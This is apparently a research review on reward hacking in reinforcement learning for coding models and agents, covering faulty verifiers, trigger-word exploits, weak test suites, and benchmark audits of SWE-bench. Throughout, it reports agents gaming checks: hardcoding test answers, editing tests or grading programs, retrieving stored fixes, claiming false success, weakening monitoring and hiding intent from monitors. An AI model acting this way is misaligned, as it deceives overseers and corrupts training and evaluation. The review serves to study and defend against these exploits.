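In one well-known case, a model improved even though its rewards were random. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update happens to strengthen a useful behavior the Qwen model already had. Another is that the model had already seen the benchmark in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500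 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The cause is still disputed. A developer who sees scores rise under an imperfect verifier should check whether random rewards produce the same rise, and should test on problems published after the model's training data was collected.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models acting as judges. The best validation reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the result with real tests, but 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. A judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random, because they depend on its input.

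### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A model can learn to exploit a verifier's errors if they depend on some feature of the answer, but not if they are random, because then nothing the model writes changes the chance of an error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this by adding deliberate faults to a perfect verifier. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the right answer is easy to determine, and trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps. Both models started with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% when the verifier had no faults.

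| Fault in the verifier | Effect on the share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | Rises more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly, after the model drops the format |
| Rejects every correct answer written in English | Rises after a longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Rises, then stalls at a lower level |
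| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Rises, then stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Even under the most severe false negatives, the models learned to produce answers the verifier would accept. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen began answering in Chinese. OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

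The false positives were more harmful because they offered an easier way to earn the reward. At the start, an ordinary attempt earned it about one time in five, while an attempt containing the trigger word always did. GRPO therefore made the trigger more common. Once nearly every answer contained it, the verifier accepted nearly all of them, so the advantages fell to zero and the model stopped learning. With the verifier that accepted near misses, this took only about 50 steps.

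The two words had such different effects because of the text that came with them. The model that learned to write "Certainly" put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution, while the model that learned to write "python" wrote a short program, which nothing ran, and then made up its output. For the sum above, it gave −33.05 instead of 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier.

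Youden's index (*J*) does not predict this collapse. The faulty verifier accepts every correct answer, so its true positive rate is always 100% and *J* can never be negative. The theory for random errors would therefore predict learning or, at worst, no change, but it assumes that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely to pass. Here a wrong answer passes if it contains "python" and fails otherwise, so training reinforces writing "python" and the invented output that follows it.

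Egashira and colleagues predict which triggers do damage using conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give answers containing the trigger. In the earlier group of eight programs, the accurate advantage was +1.7 for each of the two correct programs and −0.6 for each of the six wrong ones. A phrase that appears in one correct program and one wrong one would have a conditional advantage of about +0.6. If it appears only in wrong programs, its conditional advantage is −0.6, so rewarding the phrase would reward wrong programs.

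They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage could spread along with correct answers and also cause a plateau, while those with a negative one usually disappeared before they had any effect.

A verifier with fewer errors can therefore be worse for training. In another test, the researchers changed the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer so that it accepted them on only one side. The new verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but neither model ended up better and OLMo ended up much worse. This is probably because the one-sided error taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

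These faults were artificial and the tasks were sums, so the results do not show how often such collapses happen in coding. But language models used as judges also have triggers that nobody added deliberately. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as a correct answer. The judge in R2E-Gym that attended most to an agent's claims of success may have a similar weakness, since an agent can easily learn to claim success every time.

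### Real tests that accept wrong programs

Weak test suites produce a different kind of error. A wrong program that passes the tests once will pass them every time, so the errors do not average out as random ones do. Also, no single word or format makes every program pass. Zhang (2026) measured the effect of these errors on training in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.

The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 problems. One set earned reward for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the added tests instead. Everything else was the same, including the starting model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B), the groups of eight and the 400 training steps. Zhang ran each version five times with different random seeds. Zhang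 registered the main comparisons before seeing the results, then graded both sets with the stricter tests on 292 problems that neither had trained on.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on the held-out problems, models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher than models trained with the original ones, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The registered criterion for a harmless leak was a gap below 1.5 points, and the whole interval is below that.

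That margin looks less reassuring because training raised the held-out scores by only about two points with either set of tests. Even a completely useless reward could therefore have lowered the final scores by only about two points, and a true gap of 0.7 points would be about a third of the improvement.

Some of the apparent false positives were not errors in the original tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests and found that 47.6% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, inputs that the problem did not allow, or time limits. The share was 69% in the first version of the audit and fell as a human reviewer approved more exceptions. Counting every program that failed a stricter test as wrong would have roughly doubled the error count.

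About 15% of the rewarded programs were false positives by the mechanical definition (passing the original tests and failing the stricter ones). This share did not grow during training, partly because GRPO gives a false positive and a real solution in the same group the same advantage, and so does not favour the false positive. Only groups in which every accepted program is a false positive push the model towards false positives alone, and these made up 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program.

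The models also seem to have been writing the wrong programs before training. Zhang sampled the untrained models on problems with persistent errors and found the same wrong outputs among the programs that passed the weak tests. In the problem with the most persistent errors, the 55 truly wrong programs were all different, so the model had not converged on one wrong program that passed the tests. The tests were rewarding mistakes the model already made, and there was no sign that it had learned to look for weaknesses in the tests.

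Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, gave broadly similar results, with 45% and 63% of the audited false positives truly wrong. Zhang also trained these two for 800 steps and again found no growth in the share of groups where only false positives passed, though the test on the Llama model could easily have missed a moderate increase.

Wrong verdicts during training may have hurt performance on some problems. On 47 held-out problems whose original tests were weak, the first model scored 1.6 points higher after training with the stricter tests. But the DeepSeek model scored 1.4 points lower, so the effect may not be real.

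The study therefore shows that a weak test suite can inflate the training reward without much measurable harm to what a model learns, at least for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short runs and short problems. A larger model trained for longer may find exploits that these models never tried. An agent working in a repository has many more exploits available, such as tampering with the tests.

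### Why the studies seem to disagree

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi argue that grouping the results by type of error resolves most of the conflicts. The most important factor is whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

| Type of error | Usual effect on training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Slower learning, and a lower final score if training is short or has a KL penalty | Flipped test verdicts |
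| False positives that the model can trigger | Plateau or collapse | Any answer with "python" passes |
| False positives tied to particular tasks | Inflated reward, with little other harm measured so far | Weak MBPP tests |
| False negatives that the model can avoid | Delay, sometimes with a lower final score | Correct answers in English fail |
| Wrong reference answers that match the model's own mistakes | A loss that grows with the number of wrong answers | Mislabelled mathematics problems |

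The last row explains why Plesner and colleagues concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while Zhu and Kang concluded that noisy data is destructive. Plesner and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, whereas Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model had given, so training repeatedly rewarded the model's own mistakes. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

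This classification explains past results better than it predicts new ones. Nobody can be sure that a model won't exploit an error until the model has trained against that error, and the result may not hold for a stronger model. Conditional advantage is a step towards prediction, but computing it requires a suspected trigger and a reliable way to tell which answers are correct.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents. The training collapse with an early version of SWE-RM is relevant, but the published error rates do not show whether the agent had learned to trigger particular mistakes in the verifier.

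### Correcting noisy rewards

If a verifier's errors are random and a developer knows how often they occur, it is possible to correct for them. The usual starting point is a formula from research on mislabelled data:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For a verifier with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 20%, the corrected reward is 0.8/0.75, or 1.07, for an accepted program and −0.2/0.75, or −0.27, for a rejected one. A correct program then earns 0.95 × 1.07 − 0.05 × 0.27 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.20 × 1.07 − 0.80 × 0.27 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

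GRPO would cancel this correction if a developer applied it to the raw rewards. The correction shifts and stretches all the rewards in a group by the same amounts, and GRPO undoes both changes when it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Researchers therefore apply corrections after that step. The correction still cannot identify which verdicts were wrong. It also magnifies the noise when *J* is close to zero, because it divides by *J*.

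El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models on labelled examples and used those rates to correct the training signal. This raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 points on code compared with using the same reward models uncorrected. Some of the improvement may depend on their setup, which left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. Gupta and Joshi report that, in a short test with the limit restored, the model trained without the correction did about 6 points better than before.

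The survey also covers a correction by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false negative rate. They estimated this rate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. When the verifier's rejections depended on the answer's format, the correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang tried the same correction when wrong reference answers matched the model's own mistakes, and it did not help even when they supplied the true error rate.

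Neither correction has been tested on false positives that a model can learn to trigger. There is good reason to doubt they would work, because they assume fixed error rates, and a false positive rate can climb from nearly zero to nearly 100% as the model learns the trigger.

Other remedies change the verifier or the tasks instead of adjusting the rewards. Each has faced only some types of error:

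| Remedy | Errors in the test | Result | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the reward with both error rates | Random flips, and reward models' natural errors | Up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code | Needs accurate error rates |
| Correct it with the false negative rate | Rejections based on format, and natural errors | 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers | Fails on wrong reference answers |
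| Ask a small model about each rejected answer | Correct answers that fixed rules reject | 2.6 to 2.8 points | The small model's false positive rate is unknown |
| Retrain the judge on known triggers | Triggers that a model found in training | Prevented all eight collapses | New triggers still fool the judge 9–31% of the time |
| Use a perfect verifier on some steps | Trigger words and near misses | Prevented plateaus and, with frequent use, collapse | Few real tasks have a perfect verifier |

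Egashira and colleagues tested the last of these. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten overcame most of the harm from "Certainly" and from near misses. For "python", one step in ten only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required using the perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. By then the faulty verifier accepted everything, so the model learned only from the steps that used the perfect one.

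For test suites, Zhang shows that a developer can predict where most false positives will occur before training begins. The method samples 16 programs per problem from the untrained model, runs both the original and stricter tests, and calculates the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the stricter ones. This share predicted where false positives later earned rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. In the problems the method marked as leaky, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% in the rest. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the false positives, although Zhang did not train a model on the repaired set.

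This check can find only errors the model makes before training. To catch those it learns later, a developer needs to regularly grade a sample of its rollouts with an independent verifier and compare the result with the training reward. In Zhang's experiment, that comparison would have shown a gap that was there from the first steps and stayed about the same size. In a run like the one with "python", the training reward would approach 100% while the independent score fell, and the developer could stop the run before the model lost its ability to do the task.

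## When an agent satisfies the check and not the task

The model that learned to write "python" had a single planted fault to exploit. A coding agent has many more opportunities, because it can run commands on the machine that holds the project and sometimes the tests too. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies a check but fails the task the check stands for.

### Three ways to pass

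CodeStory's SymPy patch was, as far as anyone can tell, an honest mistake that better tests would have caught.

An agent can also fit its code to the tests it knows or expects, so that the code gives the right answers on those inputs and does little else. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) gives examples from the benchmark that *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) introduces. One patch is supposed to rewrite database queries but contains only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another adds a security option that rejects only the two arguments the tests try. The audit found passing patches like these for 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

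Finally, an agent can change the test files, or the programs that run them, so that a bad patch appears to pass. It can also find the answer by searching, because most benchmark tasks come from bugs that somebody has already fixed. The fix may still be in the repository's history, in an installed copy of the library or on the public web.

A copied fix is usually correct code, so extra tests won't reject it. In the online shop, an agent that finds a published fix for a library bug has done its job well. If an agent does the same search on a benchmark, its score no longer measures debugging skill, and if it does so in training, the training rewards the model for looking up answers.

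### How often current models do this

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 hard tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, with three runs per task. The agents could read the code and plan a fix but not edit anything. Gui blocked the network and removed all later history, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, and at least one model did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. The agents usually began with an honest attempt. When it stalled, they searched the repository's history, then git's internal storage, then the rest of the disk.

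Gui detected these searches by matching the agents' commands against a list of patterns, and gives no error rate. Some patterns are broad. For example, listing installed system libraries counts as the most serious kind of search, although programmers often have ordinary reasons to do it. Gui accepts that looking up installed packages was legitimate on one task about a broken build, and that was the only match for Claude Opus 4.8. The results also combine the three runs of each task, so they show that the behaviour is widespread but not how often it happens per run.

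*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks as bait, and logged every access to those files. When the prompt contained no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general warning against unintended solutions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solution or test files cut it to zero. Gemini's rate rose to 59.8% with the general warning, and was still 16.3% when the prompt named the folder and told the agent not to read it. In one run with that last prompt, GLM-5.2 reasoned that running the files might be allowed because the rule only covered reading them.

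The log is reliable evidence that an agent opened the files, but it misses every other kind of hack. It may also count some innocent behaviour as a hack, because the note in the folder described the contents without telling agents to keep out, and a routine search through all the project's files could open them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had done so and offered to redo the work.

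Hacking rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues tested four of their five models on two other benchmarks. The models hacked 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, but at most 2% in *EvilGenie* (2025), where earlier models had hacked mostly on ambiguous problems. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. A low rate on one benchmark therefore does not reliably predict how a model will behave elsewhere.

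*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, provides the best evidence from ordinary use. It used a language model to judge about 8,600 real sessions against written rubrics. In sessions from the public SWE-chat collection, 1.8% contained severe misrepresentation of success and 1.9% contained a severe attempt to weaken monitoring or review. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. Across both sources, the rate for each behaviour was about 1%. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the integration tests.

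These figures count only "severe" cases, in which the behaviour was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, so including milder cases would raise them. The team designed the rubrics mainly to avoid false alarms among severe cases, so the judge is probably more likely to miss a severe case than to flag one wrongly.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams read one another's code, so one accepted hack can lead to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and only code written to trick it could pass. The instructions forbade tricking the test, but an honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault. Cheating is easy to detect in this setup because no other code passes the faulty test.

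GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs.

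Rejecting the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw this code in the record still cheated, even though the code was nearly always marked as rejected. Agents seem to treat the label as permission, and the code shows them a method that passes when honest solutions fail. A harness should therefore keep rejected cheats out of what other agents read.

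Warnings worked better when they came early. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Starting a new conversation also reduced cheating. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

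Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that code could not pass without cheating. Teams with sound tests should see less cheating. Giving agents a way to report faulty tests also helps. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) combined such a channel with a rule against hacking, and the hacking rate across eight models fell from 23.6% to 5.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked more often with either measure alone. Most of the remaining hacks changed the test files.

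### Wider misbehaviour after learning to hack

Training that rewards hacks can also change how a model behaves outside coding tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, taught a pretrained model about possible hacks and then trained it in real coding environments at Anthropic. The model learned to hack, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, pretend to share its developers' aims and, when used as a coding agent, attempt sabotage. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but the problems persisted in agent tasks.

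Preventing the hacking worked, and so did using a wider variety of situations in safety training. A third effective remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, plausibly because rewarding a model for breaking rules makes it more willing to break others, and a permitted hack breaks no rule.

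*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared training on hackable tasks with ordinary coding training. On a set of problems with contradictory tests, two models hacked at rates of 52% and 13% after training on hackable tasks, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after ordinary training. But ordinary training also raised the models' rates of lying on an honesty benchmark from about 18% to 25% and 23%, so hacking may not explain every bad change that follows coding training.

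### Grading in a fresh environment

If the grader runs in the environment where the agent worked, its verdict depends on programs the agent could have changed. The original harness for SWE-bench Pro restored the test files before grading but not the programs that ran them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* shows that an agent could get full marks by replacing one of those programs, without editing any source code. The new harness saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the task and runs the tests there.

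*One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a similar procedure that adds the hidden tests only after applying the patch, so the agent never has access to them.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested such measures on several models. Together, the measures cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Isolating the grader better was the most effective single measure, reducing exploits by 41.5%. Restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%.

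### Keeping tests and history out of reach

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, report how often they saw each hack while developing a training system, before they added defences.

| Behaviour | How often | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to one commit during the run, and restore it for grading |
| Downloading the published fix | 1.9% | Block network access from a separate process that the agent cannot change |
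| Editing test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading, and undo any edits to test files |

The network block has to withstand a capable agent. Transluce's Zhang mentions that an internal OpenAI agent broke into a production database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

Cleaning a repository's history is also harder than it looks, because git can keep a commit's data after someone deletes the branch that contained it. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes a harness that removed this data and checked the result before each run. A later audit of 386 run records still found five leaks, all from older commits in the task's legitimate history. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents also recovered solutions from build output and spare copies of the source code.

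In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, of the code editor company Cursor, had a model audit 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted the network, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, but the rate fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer.

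Gui found no clear case of cheating by the same model, but Gui's agents worked on different tasks and could not edit files. The wording of the prompt may also matter. Jain notes that attempts to cheat became more common when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

Blocking access makes a search fail, but it doesn't stop the agent from trying. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) removed later history, then ran three open models with and without network access. In half of the tests, they also told the agent to write its own solution using only the repository provided. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

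| Condition | Runs with an attempted shortcut | Runs that passed with a successful shortcut | All runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on | 90.1% | 72.1% | 89.6% |
| Network off | 91.0% | 26.3% | 76.9% |
| Network on, with the instruction | 13.8% | 5.7% | 76.9% |
| Network off, with the instruction | 13.2% | 6.6% | 79.0% |

The instruction worked on all three models, and on a second benchmark it cut attempts from 55.5–89.1% of runs to 0.9–10.3%.

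Three language models classified the runs by majority vote. On a sample of Qwen's runs, people agreed with the panel on 87.8% of attempts and 82.3% of successes. The panel also counted code the model recalled from its training data as a shortcut, while Gui treats using such code as honest work. With the network off, the instruction removed most of the successful shortcuts without lowering the pass rate. Either the model did not need the code it recalled, or it kept using it but stopped mentioning it.

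### Restoring test files and adding held-out tests

Du and colleagues undo edits to the test files before grading, which prevents the simplest kind of interference. The harness can keep any new tests the agent wrote as part of the patch, as long as it grades with the original files.

An agent can still fit its code to restored tests, which is a reason to hold some tests back. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent see tests that exercise each feature separately and grades it on hidden tests that combine those features. Code that looks up expected answers in a table might pass the visible tests but would probably fail the hidden ones.

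New tests can also catch hacks and honest mistakes that earlier tests accepted. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* examined 5,016 attempts in the SWE-smith training collection and confirmed 324 wrong fixes. The audit produced a working test for 290 of them, but none of the tests written for the other 34 met the audit's conditions.

### Reviewing the patches that passed

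Developers tend to investigate failures, but a successful hack is recorded as a pass. A reviewer needs the record of the run as well as the patch, because a copied fix looks like any other correct fix.

Automatic detectors can help choose which runs a person should review. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) tested two on attempts at terminal tasks, setting each to flag 5% of honest runs. A language-model judge caught 71% of the hacks in a set of 442 runs. A simple statistical classifier caught 83% in a set of 690, which also included runs by agents that refused to hack. If 20 of a team's 1,000 passing runs were hacks, the classifier would flag about 17 of them along with 49 honest runs. Only about a quarter of its flags would be correct, which is too few to reject patches automatically.

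The judge also gave high suspicion scores to agents that refused instructions to hack, with a median of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for ordinary runs. A team that punished every flagged run would also punish agents that discussed a loophole but did not use it.

### How hacked solutions fell from 28.57% to 0.56%

*The Verification Horizon* combines a review of the tasks with a review of the agent's behaviour in training. The Qwen team had already removed later commits from the repositories and disabled the network where tasks did not need it. They then reviewed training runs of the Qwen-Turbo model and still found many suspicious actions.

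| Behaviour | Share of runs | Share of those runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Interfering with the grading program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a stored solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |

Retrieving a stored solution was the only behaviour associated with a clearly higher pass rate. The low pass rates for the other behaviours may mean that the defences were working, or that agents resort to these tactics when a task is hard.

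The team's method has two parts:

- **A task filter.** An agent explores each training task and judges whether the description is clear and whether the tests match it. The filter is meant to remove cases such as a description that depends on a private Slack discussion, or a test that requires a spelling mistake.
- **A behaviour monitor.** An automated review examines the whole run, including commands, files read, network access and edits, for the behaviours in the table. It can catch a copied fix that every test would accept.

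With both in place, the share of tasks that the model solved by hacking on three versions of SWE-bench fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved without hacking rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate therefore fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. A developer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the model had got worse, even though it solved about 50% more tasks without hacking.

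The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two parts. Monitoring during training also risks teaching models to hide their intent. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues in which models did this and kept hacking when penalised by a monitor that read their reasoning. A detector that played no part in training would best confirm a figure as low as 0.56%.

### Repairing the verifier after each exploit

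Developers can also look for weaknesses in a verifier before agents find them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, when told to pass 1,860 terminal tasks without solving them, succeeded on 22%. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports 16% for a slightly larger pool of tasks. The agents were told to hack, so these figures measure how weak the verifiers are, not how often agents would exploit them unprompted.

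After an attack succeeds, the developer can repair the verifier and let the attacker try again, but one round of repair may not be enough. The benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* came out after a 404-hour repair, and the audit mentioned earlier still found hacks on 23 of the 100 tasks it sampled. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* then produced a further repair for all 23 and ran it to confirm that it worked.

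After each repair, a developer should rerun the verifier on several different correct solutions, because a verifier that rejected everything would also stop every attack. Developers can repeat this cycle of attack, repair and retesting before and during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a dedicated hacking agent that probes each environment before training, followed by audits throughout the training run.

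### What stricter checks cost

Isolation usually has little downside. In *SWE-Master* (2026), an agent that could not use git commands solved 61.4% of tasks, compared with 58.4% for one that could. When Du and colleagues packaged the grading tools with each task so that grading needed no network, median verification time rose by about one second.

However, careless isolation can make correct work fail. Some projects read their version number from git tags, so *One to More, More to One* keeps the older tags in its ordinary training tasks. Its grader also removes unsupported binary changes from patches, which could break a correct fix that needs a new image or data file. Jain's harness blocks the web but allows downloads from approved package registries.

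The online shop needs only some of these defences. Its new bugs have no stored fix to hide, so its agent can learn from the project's history and published documentation. The shop already tests patches in a clean copy. It should also restore the original tests, keep some tests hidden and have a person read a sample of the runs that passed. If it later uses past bugs to measure or train its agent, it will also need to block the agent's access to the project's history and the network.

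## What wrong verdicts do to benchmark scores

The online shop will probably choose its coding agent by comparing benchmark scores. A score is the share of tasks where the agent's patch passed the hidden tests, so it is affected both by wrong patches that passed and by correct patches that failed.

Suppose an agent can write a correct patch for 70% of the tasks in a 100-task benchmark. On 20 tasks the tests are too strict and reject every patch, and on another 10 they are too weak and accept every patch. The agent passes 49 of the 70 sound tasks and all 10 weak ones, so it scores 59%. Repairing only the strict tests raises the score to 73%, which is too high. With 9 strict tasks and 21 weak ones, the agent would score 70%, its true rate, even though the tests would reject about six correct patches and accept about six wrong ones.

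### Building SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o, in the best open-source harness, solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Part of that gain came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

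Both ratings concerned faults that make good patches fail. A developer could write in a comment box that the tests were easy to game, but nobody searched systematically for wrong patches that would pass. Other researchers later did, and *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites their audit, which found at least one wrong patch that passed for 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

### Why OpenAI dropped it

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

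| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of the developers' code ("narrow" tests) | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions the description leaves out ("wide" tests) | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task with narrow tests, a user of the code checker Pylint asks for type hints to appear in its diagrams. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses a different name makes the tests crash. In a SymPy task with the other common fault, the tests cover three bugs that the developers fixed in one function, but the task describes only one of them.

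The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many of those have weak tests.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.0% in the SWE-PROOF experiments, so it must have passed at least seven faulty tasks. Some of these tasks may be difficult rather than impossible, but a model can also pass a faulty task because it has memorized the answer.

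### Answers in the training data

Models train on public code, and every SWE-bench task comes from a public repository, so the tasks or their solutions can appear in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) cite a study that found a 10.6% overlap between SWE-bench Verified and the training data of StarCoder, an open model.

OpenAI tested three newer models for contamination. GPT-5 knew each task's description, tests and fix, and had 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal details of the task. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much in its questions. All three models reproduced task-specific details for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and gave the description and the developers' fix almost word for word. These probes show that the models had memorised some tasks, but not how many points this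 added to their scores.

Contamination matters more when tests are too strict, because a strict test may fail an agent that has never seen the fix and pass one that remembers it, even if both are equally good at programming. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description never explicitly asks for. GPT-5.2 added it after recalling that Django had introduced such a parameter at around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. That is slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months.

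### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them public. In July it published an audit of those tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts.

OpenAI then reviewed the 286 tasks in two ways. In the first review, investigator agents ran tests and studied the code around each change, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers separately examined each task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The faults fell into four main groups.

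| Fault | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests, which enforce details the prompt does not specify | Too low |
| Underspecified prompts, which omit requirements that the tests enforce | Too low |
| Misleading prompts, which contradict the tests or point to the wrong behaviour | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests, which check only part of the requested feature | Too high |

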